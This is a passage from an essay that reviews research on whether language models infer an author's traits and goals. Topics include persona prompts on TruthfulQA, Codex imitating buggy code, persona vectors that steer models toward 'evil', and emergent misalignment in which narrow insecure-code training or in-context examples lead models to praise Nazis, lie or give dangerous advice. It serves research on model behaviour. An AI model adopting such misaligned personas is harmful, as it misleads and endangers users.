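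Ratings, ages and occupations are things someone might infer about an author, so the study mainly tests the inverse direction, from text to author. To tell whether the same knowledge improves the forward model, we would need to know how much the earlier texts help predict the author's next words. Soni and colleagues cite earlier work in which grouping texts by author improved next-word prediction in a version of GPT-2, but that model had only 124 million parameters. A larger model might already infer more from the current text and so gain less from the earlier ones.

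## Whether cues about the author change what a model writes next

The simpler form of the dependence test can show whether a model uses what it has inferred about an author. An experimenter changes the evidence about the author in the prompt, keeps the task the same, and compares the continuations.

A cue about the author can be a description, a demonstration or an incidental sign. A description states who is writing, for example "a careful professor". A demonstration shows the author at work, for example in their answers to earlier questions. An incidental sign is something the author didn't mean to reveal, such as a spelling mistake or a bug in a program. A description supplies the author's traits, so the model only needs to map those traits to words. With a demonstration or an incidental sign, it has to infer the traits first.

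### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They gave the questions to the largest version of GPT-3, a base model, and varied the text that came before them. The default opening was six trivia questions with answers. Another attributed the same six answers to a Professor Smith, who had instructions to research carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A third consisted of three answers by a conspiracy theorist, including one about a global cabal of satanic elites.

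| Opening | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default trivia | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Andreas cites this experiment as evidence that models represent an author's goals, and gives the default score as roughly 38%. The original figure is 20%, so the Professor Smith prompt raised the score by more than Andreas reports. But "I have no comment" counts as a true answer, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 percentage points. The blog post and chat prompts, which don't describe a careful author, produced more answers that were both true and informative than the Professor Smith prompt did.

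When GPT-3 answered as Professor Smith, 34% of its informative answers were true, compared with 19% under the default opening, so it wasn't withholding answers at random. The chat reached 31%, though, so little of this improvement depends on the professor. The default score is also artificially low, since Lin and colleagues kept 437 of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong with that opening. On the other 380, the average truth score still rose from 0.28 to 0.60. The description clearly changed what GPT-3 wrote, but mostly because GPT-3 followed the stated rule about when to decline.

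The conspiracy theorist prompt is better evidence that GPT-3 inferred something about the author. With this prompt, GPT-3 gave informative answers as often as before, but fewer of its answers were true. Some of its errors were also ones a conspiracy theorist might make. When asked for investments with no risk, it recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies, although none of the three demonstrations was about investing. The falsehood of the earlier answers would not by itself explain this particular error. However, the researchers picked this example to illustrate the effect, and they don't report how often the errors fit so well.

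Several models from 2021 and 2022 scored higher on TruthfulQA. One of them, from Anthropic, had extra training to behave as if its prompt always asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a multiple-choice form of the test, larger versions of this model were more truthful than smaller ones, but without the extra training they were less truthful, as with GPT-3. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the Professor Smith comparison on a current model.

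### Buggy code after buggy code

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested whether mistakes in a prompt affect the code a model writes next. Their model, Codex, is a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. They gave it 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. These solutions were either correct or had a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models.

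*Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes the result as unwanted imitation and notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. In the training data, buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor should respond more strongly to bugs. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the bugs confused Codex, but they think this is unlikely to be a large factor because public code contains many bugs of this kind.

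Some prompts included a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, but this helped only a little. That makes sense if Codex was predicting what a programmer would write. The bugs are evidence about the author's skill, and the comment adds little to that evidence because nearly all programmers want their code to work.

A similar-looking result has a different explanation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had four models finish functions whose first part contained a potential bug. The models solved 0.5% to 3% of these problems, compared with 41% to 55% when the first part was sound. Sometimes a model wrote the same ending it would have written for sound code, and that ending no longer worked. At other times it seemed to react to the potential bug but couldn't find a way around it. A model can fail in either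 way without inferring anything about the programmer. This explanation fits the Codex result less well, because those bugs were in separate, finished functions and Codex could start the new one afresh.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Codex experiment on a recent model. Current models write far better code than Codex did, but they may still respond to bugs in the prompt. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that all models still produce some bugs, and that correct, relevant examples in the prompt can substantially reduce them. Such examples also show how to do the task, so they may help without the model inferring anything about the author.

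### Copying the text or inferring the author

Codex might have had no representation of the programmer. It could have learned that code quality tends to stay the same within a file, and continued at that quality. GPT-3 could likewise have continued the tone of the conspiracy theorist's answers without representing their author.

To rule this out, an experimenter can put the cue in one subject and look for an effect in another. If a bug in a sorting function made a model's next remark about medieval history less accurate, the model couldn't just be matching the code's quality, and something more general, such as "this person is careless", would have to connect the two.

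In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) prompted models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families with examples of bad behavior in one narrow area. The examples led the models to give misaligned answers to harmless questions about other subjects. Larger models were typically more susceptible. Fine-tuning on narrow examples can have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't change the models' parameters.

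Afonin and colleagues explain the result as a conflict between safety training and the tendency to follow the context. They support this with the finding that telling a model to prioritize safety weakened the effect, while telling it to prioritize the context strengthened it. This may explain how strongly the examples influence a model, but not what the model takes from them. Examples about one subject don't determine how to answer a question about another unless the model has extracted something that applies to both.

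The model may not be inferring an author, since a model that only summarized the context as "the answers here are harmful" would behave the same way. A better cue would point to a particular person whose other opinions are neither good nor bad in general. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post, describes a similar test. It used datasets of narrow facts that can make a model take on a broad persona when it is fine-tuned on them. Putting the facts in the prompt sometimes had the same effect, but not for the datasets about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

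### Personas in the answers to nonsense questions

The workshop paper *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025) describes a cue that affects behavior with no obvious connection to it. The researchers told a model to act as one of two personas, one of which gives dangerous advice in a single area such as medicine, finance or sports. After the model answered some questions in that area, they asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The probabilities of "yes" and "no" differed slightly between the personas.

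The researchers chose the nonsense questions that best separated the personas and paired each with the answer that one persona favored. They put these pairs into a new conversation that didn't mention a persona, then measured whether the model gave more probability to safe or dangerous advice. As a control, they used the same questions in the same order with random answers.

In most cases, answers from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more likely than random answers did. Each answer can be very weak evidence of the persona, but many answers together can be strong evidence. If every answer were 1.2 times as likely from the dangerous persona as from the safe one, twenty of them would multiply the odds of the dangerous persona by about 38.

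The random-answer control rules out an effect of the questions themselves, and the topic of teaspoons doesn't set a dangerous tone. With Mistral Small 24B, answers collected after advice in one area also affected advice in the others. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area, and the cues barely changed the model's financial advice.

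Radmard acknowledges that the effect also depends on carefully selected questions and on measuring probabilities instead of written answers. And when the researchers removed the persona instruction but left the dangerous advice in the first conversation, the nonsense answers pushed Mistral toward safer advice. Radmard suggests that the model had switched to a defensive persona after the unexplained dangerous advice.

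Even if the effect is reliable, it supports direct recognition over inverse planning. Someone who wants to give dangerous medical advice has no reason to say that teaspoons whistle symphonies. The link between the persona and the answer is an accident of how the model works, so it can't be predicted from what the persona wants. The model was also interpreting answers it had produced itself. An ordinary author's answers to the same questions would follow different patterns or no pattern at all.

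### Does more evidence have a larger effect?

Bayes' rule predicts how quickly a cue's effect should grow with repetition. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five programmers is careless and that careless programmers put bugs in half of their functions, while the others do so in 5%. Each buggy function then makes the odds that its author is careless ten times higher.

| Buggy functions seen | Probability that the author is careless | Chance of a bug in the next function |
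|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 71% | 37% |
| 2 | 96% | 48% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50% |

The chance of another bug levels off at 50% because even the careless programmer gets half of the functions right. If a model just matched the local rate of bugs, that chance would approach 100%. Chen and colleagues used either three examples or none, so their experiment can't distinguish these two curves. Distinguishing them would also require knowing how often real programmers make mistakes, since some may write bugs nearly every time.

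*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* measured such a curve for personas. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples in which an assistant said whether it would make a given statement. The answers fit one of five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. "Yes" was the right answer for half of the statements, so the model couldn't do well by always giving the same answer.

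Under simple Bayesian updating, each example adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. The researchers instead fitted

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b reflects how plausible the persona was beforehand, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how much the effect of each further example shrinks. If b is −4 and γ is 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 8 examples when α is 0, but only after 64 when α is 0.5. With another term for steering, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at levels of steering left out of the fitting.

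Llama's answers did follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off, and the evidence added up more slowly than simple updating implies. A good Bayesian might also give later examples less weight, because two similar statements from one questionnaire reveal less about a person than two independent ones. But the researchers fitted α to the model's behavior and didn't calculate how much the examples overlapped, so we can't tell whether Llama discounted them by the right amount.

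The formula also fits a task without a persona, in which the model learns from examples that the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral" have swapped meanings. The curve is therefore evidence that models weigh hypotheses about the context in a roughly Bayesian way, but it gives little evidence about whether those hypotheses concern people.

Effects that carry over from one subject to another also grow with the number of examples. An earlier version of *Emergent Misalignment Via In-context Learning* reported that 2% to 17% of answers were misaligned after 64 examples, and up to 58% after 256. Repeating a single example would be a useful comparison, because the tenth copy of a sentence adds almost no information about its author. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues study prompts that repeat one assertion without limit. As their title indicates, repetition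 doesn't shift every answer.

### When the prompt describes the author

Describing the author to a model tests how well it predicts what a known kind of author would say, but not whether it infers what the author is like. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied 57 attributes one at a time, including age, values and risk tolerance. The study used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each a base model and its post-trained version. Each prompt described a person and a situation and offered a choice between two answers. An attribute's effect was measured as the change in the log odds of the answers when that attribute changed.

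Post-training multiplied the average size of these effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, usually without reversing their direction. Some effects changed more than others. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Knowing how training had changed each combination on 181 questions slightly improved predictions for 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, the typical error was 1.010 log-odds units, compared with 1.054 when assuming that training had scaled every effect equally.

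A model can follow an explicit description closely and still fail to adapt to hints in a conversation, so this need not conflict with the finding by Kang and colleagues that post-training gives a model one fixed personality. Post-trained models may also be more confident, which would make every difference in log odds larger. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* adds that a requested personality can be present inside a model but too weak to overcome its default assistant-like behavior.

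The effects were much smaller when the description was longer. In base models, a trait inserted into a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. Some reduction is reasonable because a detailed profile may already imply the trait, but a loss of 90% or more is harder to justify when the trait bears directly on the question. Zhou and colleagues note that prompt length and the trait's position may also matter, and that effects this small are sensitive to rounding errors in the computation.

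A model can respond strongly to a description of a person but inaccurately. In a separate comparison with US surveys, the models predicted the direction of a difference between two groups only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. If a model predicts this poorly when it is told the type of person, inferring the type from a text won't help it much. The largest current models may do better, but the study didn't test any.

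### The author's type and the author's purpose

Most of these cues identify a type of author, such as a conspiracy theorist, a bad programmer or a moral nihilist. Inverse planning also requires a model to respond to what the author is trying to achieve. The Professor Smith prompt gives the professor a job title, a goal and a rule about when to decline to answer, and Lin and colleagues changed all three together. A prompt in which the same professor writes a humor column would help separate the effect of the job from the effect of the goal.

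Zhou and colleagues combined a person's country, the United States or India, with a preference that either did or didn't matter for the question. A planner should rely less on the country once it has the relevant preference, because the country is mostly useful as a clue to preferences. Post-training moved three of the six pairs tested in this direction and one in the opposite direction, with no clear change in the other two. These results measure only the change due to training, so they don't show how closely any of the models resembles a planner.

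*Personas Are Not People* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two prompts for predicting how someone reacts to an advertisement. One lists facts such as race, age and income. The other adds to these a current concern, such as wariness of medical institutions. The concern gives a reason for the reaction, while the demographic facts only make some reactions more likely. But both prompts state their information outright, so neither requires the model to infer a purpose.

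The stated motive for a behavior can change what a model learns from it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code caused broad misalignment, but not when the training data gave a benign reason for writing the code, such as teaching security.

A similar experiment could use the prompt alone. Suppose a file contains three buggy functions, followed by an empty function and the heading "Explanation of the errors". In one version, earlier comments suggest that the author is a beginner who thinks the code works. In the other, they suggest, without saying so outright, that the author is a teacher preparing a debugging exercise. Both authors are likely to write another buggy function, but only the teacher is likely to explain the errors correctly, because the teacher knows what is wrong and wants students to understand it. A model that only matched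 the quality of the file would write a poor explanation in both versions. If a model wrote a correct explanation only in the teacher's version, its prediction would depend on why the bugs were there. It might still have learned this pattern from the many debugging exercises online, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with a less familiar reason for writing bad code.

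## Representations of speakers and plans inside models

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can edit them directly instead of changing cues in the prompt. An inverse planner would need a variable that represents the author's goals and beliefs, and a process that turns that variable into words. Most experiments test for only one of these.

### One number for a reviewer's opinion

An early example is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a network for a month to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, roughly one character at a time. The training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favorable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that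 used all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues then held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At the positive value, the network produced praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" At the negative value, it produced mostly complaints, with an occasional sentence of praise.

The unit therefore passes the recovery and dependence tests. A reviewer's opinion of a product is part of the reviewer's state of mind, but the unit may represent only the tone of the words. A classifier based on short word sequences, with no language model, scored 91.9% on the same film reviews, so those sequences contained nearly all the information needed to classify the reviews. The unit's value also changed with the tone of each passage, whereas a reviewer's overall verdict usually stays the same throughout a review.

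### Directions for character traits

In larger models, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a pattern across many units. Chen and colleagues introduced a standard method for finding such directions in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works. To find a vector for "evil", the researchers write some prompts that encourage evil answers and others that encourage harmless ones. The model answers the same questions under both. A second language model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the answers that fail. They then average the model's internal states at one layer over the remaining answers and subtract:

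v = average state in evil answers − average state in harmless answers

To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to its state at that layer for every token it writes, which makes its answers more evil. For example, an evil answer to a question about a neighbor's lost wallet is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four such vectors through the training of OLMo-3 7B, using 17 copies of the model saved along the way. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a malicious man named Alex and asked what he would do. The method produced working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed even earlier, when the model could not yet write coherently enough for the method to work. The traits developed at different times. The "evil" vector soon reached its full effect, while the "humorous" vector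 barely worked by the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones (their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction), but they could still steer the post-trained model. Post-training therefore didn't create these directions, which supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training draws on personas a model has already learned.

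The vectors came from text about a character, Alex, but they changed how the Assistant answered. Marks and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, in which researchers found features that were active on text where people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they added these features to the Assistant's states, it behaved the same way. Both results suggest that a model uses some of the same machinery for a person it reads about and for the persona it writes as. But there could be a simpler explanation. If a vector represents cruelty as a subject, adding it might make any text crueler, whoever is speaking.

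The early onset suggests that the model relies on direct recognition, at least at first. After 0.22% of its training, a model is unlikely to have a general ability to work out what a malicious person would do in a new situation. It has more likely learned which wordings go with malice. Later training could connect the same direction to something closer to planning.

### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of personas. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers for each role. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the model's internal states for each role and found the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant.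 The models' default persona lay close to the consultant end. They defined the Assistant axis as the average state of the default persona minus the average across the roles.

Steering along this axis changes who the model presents itself as. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced cryptic, mystical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Lu and colleagues also found that editing the states only when they fell below a typical value on the axis reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

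They also added the axis from a post-trained model to the corresponding base model, then had the base model complete openings such as "My job is to". More of the completions then read as if written by therapists and consultants, and fewer as if written by people with a religious purpose. The openings didn't specify who was writing, so the edit changed what kind of writer the base model continued as.

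A good estimate of a speaker should also accumulate evidence. Lu and colleagues tracked the models' position on the axis through simulated conversations. It stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about code, and drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), and Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on that message than on the model's previous position. The models therefore seem to react to the situation more than they accumulate evidence about a fixed persona. But messages within a conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones.

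### A representation of value

While a trait such as "evil" describes what kind of thing someone tends to write, a goal ranks outcomes, so it can lead to different words in different circumstances. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closer to finding a variable that works like a goal. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which one the model chose to complete, and gave each task the utility score that best explained the choices. They then trained a probe to predict a task's score from the model's internal states after it read that task alone. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

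The probe could have learned which subjects the Assistant tends to choose. To check this, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play an evil persona and applied the same probe to 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher on average with the default Assistant, but harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher with the evil persona. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model's summaries of the same conversations, still gave harmless tasks higher scores with the evil persona. The tasks were the same for both personas, so the first probe seems to have detected how the current persona valued them.

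This representation also affects choices. When the probe's direction was added to the words of one task and subtracted from the words of the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the edit. The same direction, found using only the Assistant, moved that chance from about 5% to 95% for six other personas.

The preference vector resembles the reward R(a, g) in the softmax planner. It gives each option a value that depends on who is choosing, and a higher value makes the option more likely. A persona vector has no separate value for each option, because researchers add the same quantity whatever the model is writing about.

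The personas only partly share this representation. The evil persona's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), and the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but better than assuming that both personas have the same preferences. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen, and the probe didn't transfer between the default Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as approval.

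Choosing a task one likes doesn't require a plan either. The walk to the far shop has value only because it leads to tea, so a planner has to calculate that value from beliefs about the shops. In these experiments, the value came from liking the task itself. The prompts also described most of the personas, so the model didn't have to infer those personas' goals from their writing.

### Planning a rhyme

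A process that turns goals into words would have to prepare for later words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two parts of this preparation. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word.

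*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers had broken the model's internal states down into features, each of which roughly corresponds to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which introduces the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

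They then added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, and often changed the rest of the line to fit. For example, a line about a tall stack of books became one about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans.

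When a model predicts someone else's poem, a plan of this kind is also a guess about the poet's intentions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "rabbit" and "habit" are equally likely endings, and that a poet planning to end on "rabbit" writes "like" 30% of the time, while one planning to end on "habit" does so 5% of the time. An inverse planner that reads "like" should raise the probability of "rabbit" from 0.5 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. In the experiments with Haiku, researchers edited the plan and observed the words that followed. A test of the inverse direction would check whether editing the earlier words changes the features for the plan.

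The evidence for planning is less consistent in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an", while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the larger model does plan one word ahead. In couplets, adding features for a new rhyme changed the last word to match it about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. The models mostly wrote the second line without planning its rhyme, then used the first line's ending when they were nearly done.

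In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models, including several Qwen-3 models. They gave each model only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and had it fill in the ending. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even when steering had originally supplied that rhyme. On this evidence, models with as few as a billion parameters do some backward planning.

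The steering vectors may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues made each one by averaging a model's states over lines that end in a given sound. Lines that end in "light" and "night" share subjects as well as a sound, so the vector might move the model toward writing about light. A line about light would tend to end in "-ight" even if the model didn't work back from the rhyme.

Steering worked in every model when the researchers edited the last word of the first line, but this could simply change the sound that the model later retrieves to make the rhyme. Steering at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan, and only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They could read the coming rhyme from the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma 3 27B relied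 on that information.

In stories, the evidence that models plan ahead extends only to the next event. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and classified 23,355 events by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world. Probes on the models' states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than the overall frequency of each type did. But they outperformed predictors that used only the text so far only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore come from what the story had already made likely.

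All these models are small or old compared with the best ones of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with size, so current models may plan further ahead.

### Why plans may be weaker after human text

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a Bayesian explanation for why models seem to plan only a short way ahead. On their account, a model weighs possible continuations s of a prompt I by

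P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) P(s)

where P(s) is how common the continuation is in general, and P(I | s) is how well it fits the prompt. People write differently from language models, so a human-written prompt leaves the model less certain about what fits, and the general tendency has more influence. As the model adds its own text, the fit becomes clearer and the plan changes.

Suppose a common continuation has a prior probability of 0.8 and the one that fits the prompt has 0.2. If the evidence in the prompt favors the second by only 2 to 1, its probability rises to 0.33, and the model starts with the wrong plan. If the model's own text later raises that ratio to 20 to 1, the probability becomes 0.83. A probe that read the early plan would predict the later text badly, even though the model had a plan at every point.

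Yan and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct write lists of random human heights. As the lists grew, upcoming numbers became easier to predict from the models' internal states. But the models always wrote the most likely next token, so their lists may have become repetitive. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model wouldn't need to plan.

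In a second experiment, each model continued 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, then continued 64 numbers it had written itself. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original sample and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. But with true averages of 30 and −30, its first number was less accurate after its own sample. Qwen showed no significant difference in any of the seven comparisons. The evidence for the theory is mixed, and Yan and colleagues note that results may differ for ordinary prose.

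If they are right, the theory matters for predicting authors, because a base model nearly always continues text that people wrote, and its expectations about where that text is going would stay vague. But vague expectations may also be correct, because a human author might take the text in many directions. A model can predict its own next paragraph well because it will write that paragraph itself.

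### Tracking what a character believes

An inverse planner also needs to represent beliefs, including false ones, and use them to predict actions. The general mismatch-tracking components that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could supply these beliefs. An experimenter could test this by editing a character's belief in the model's states and checking whether the character's behavior changes. For example, if the edit made the states represent Linda as knowing that David wants the job, she should stop asking him for a reference.

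*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a reason to test this directly. It studies agents moving through a grid world, so the beliefs are the agents' own, not a character's. When the agents made a bad move, their states often contained the information needed for a good one. Editing their written reasoning strongly changed which moves they preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive they were had much less effect. Changes in the accuracy of their stated beliefs explained only a small part of their changes of mind.

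### Editing a goal and changing the obstacle

Both direct recognition and inverse planning could explain why a trait direction steers a model's output. They could also explain the skill vector in the chess network and the misaligned persona feature that researchers have found in fine-tuned models. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by editing a represented goal and then changing the obstacles to it.

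In the letters about library fees, Ben doesn't use the library, and he opposes the fee whether or not the library is at risk. Suppose an experimenter finds the direction that represents how much a letter writer values the library, and raises Ben's value along it from 0 to 5, the same as Ana's.

| What the edited direction is | Ben opposes fee when library is safe | Ben opposes fee when library would close |
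|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95% | 95% |
| A goal that a planner uses | 95% | 12% |
| A label in a table of author types | 95% | 95% |
| A tendency to support fees | 12% | 12% |

A goal changes the letter only when the fee would save the library, while a tendency to support fees changes it either way. The last row is for an edit strong enough to match the planner's change when the library would close. The obstacle should also be unfamiliar, so that a table of author types is unlikely to cover it.

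*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the closest published experiment. It had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid, then replaced the model's internal states with those from a version of the grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing the states at a single layer never changed the next move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always did. In a control where both versions called for the same move, the move stayed the same all 144 times. But replacing the states at every layer is close to showing the model the other grid, so it doesn't isolate a representation of the goal. The failure at single layers suggests that the relevant information is spread out, or that later layers can recover it from elsewhere.

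As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published the test for an author's goal in ordinary text, but the preference vector could be used to attempt it. Gilg and colleagues changed the value of the tasks that Gemma was choosing between. An experimenter could instead change the value of an outcome, such as the library staying open, and leave the words for the possible actions alone. If Gemma then wrote in favor of whichever action kept the library open, even when that action changed, it would be using the represented value as a planner does.

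## What fine-tuning teaches a model about the author it imitates

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a few thousand examples can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a cue in a prompt affects only the text that follows that prompt. If the fine-tuned model behaves differently on subjects the examples never mentioned, the change may reveal what it inferred about the examples' author.

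The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad behavior in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of misaligned answers in the original study at 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

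Betley and colleagues also used two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One contained secure code in response to the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the code, with no need to assume malicious intentions. *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026.

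### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues generalize this idea by treating fine-tuning as similar to conditioning on evidence. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and they predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2% of the authors who might be writing the assistant's answers are malicious. A malicious author puts a security flaw in half of their code, while a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 1%. After one insecure answer that nobody asked for, the probability of malice is

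(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0198 = 0.51.

If the user did ask for insecure code, and both kinds of author would supply it 95% of the time, the probability is

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.02.

The code is no longer evidence of malice, because the request gives both a malicious author and a harmless one a reason to write it. Similarly, if an onlooker knows that a customer thinks the near shop is closed, her walk to the far shop is no evidence of whether she prefers tea.

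Fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but in a simple case it pushes in the same direction. Suppose a model's prediction is a weighted average over authors, and training can change only the weights, which we can write as wₐ = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b). For a request x and an answer y, the slope of log p(y | x) with respect to θₐ is

P(a | x, y) − wₐ

The slope for an author is that author's posterior probability minus the prior. In the example, the slope for malice is 0.51 − 0.02 = 0.49 when nobody asked for the flaw, and zero when the user did. But fine-tuning a real network can change more than the weights on different authors. For instance, the network could learn that well-meaning assistants write insecure code, while the weight on malice stays the same.

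The calculation also leaves out authors who are incompetent but not malicious. If 10% of authors were incompetent and wrote insecure code as often as malicious ones, no number of insecure answers would distinguish the two. The probability of malice would level off at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 0.17. A model that averaged over both kinds of author would give malicious answers only some of the time, as GPT-4o did. But how often GPT-4o did so depends heavily on the questions, so we can't treat its rates of malicious answers as posterior probabilities.

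### Giving the bad behavior a reason

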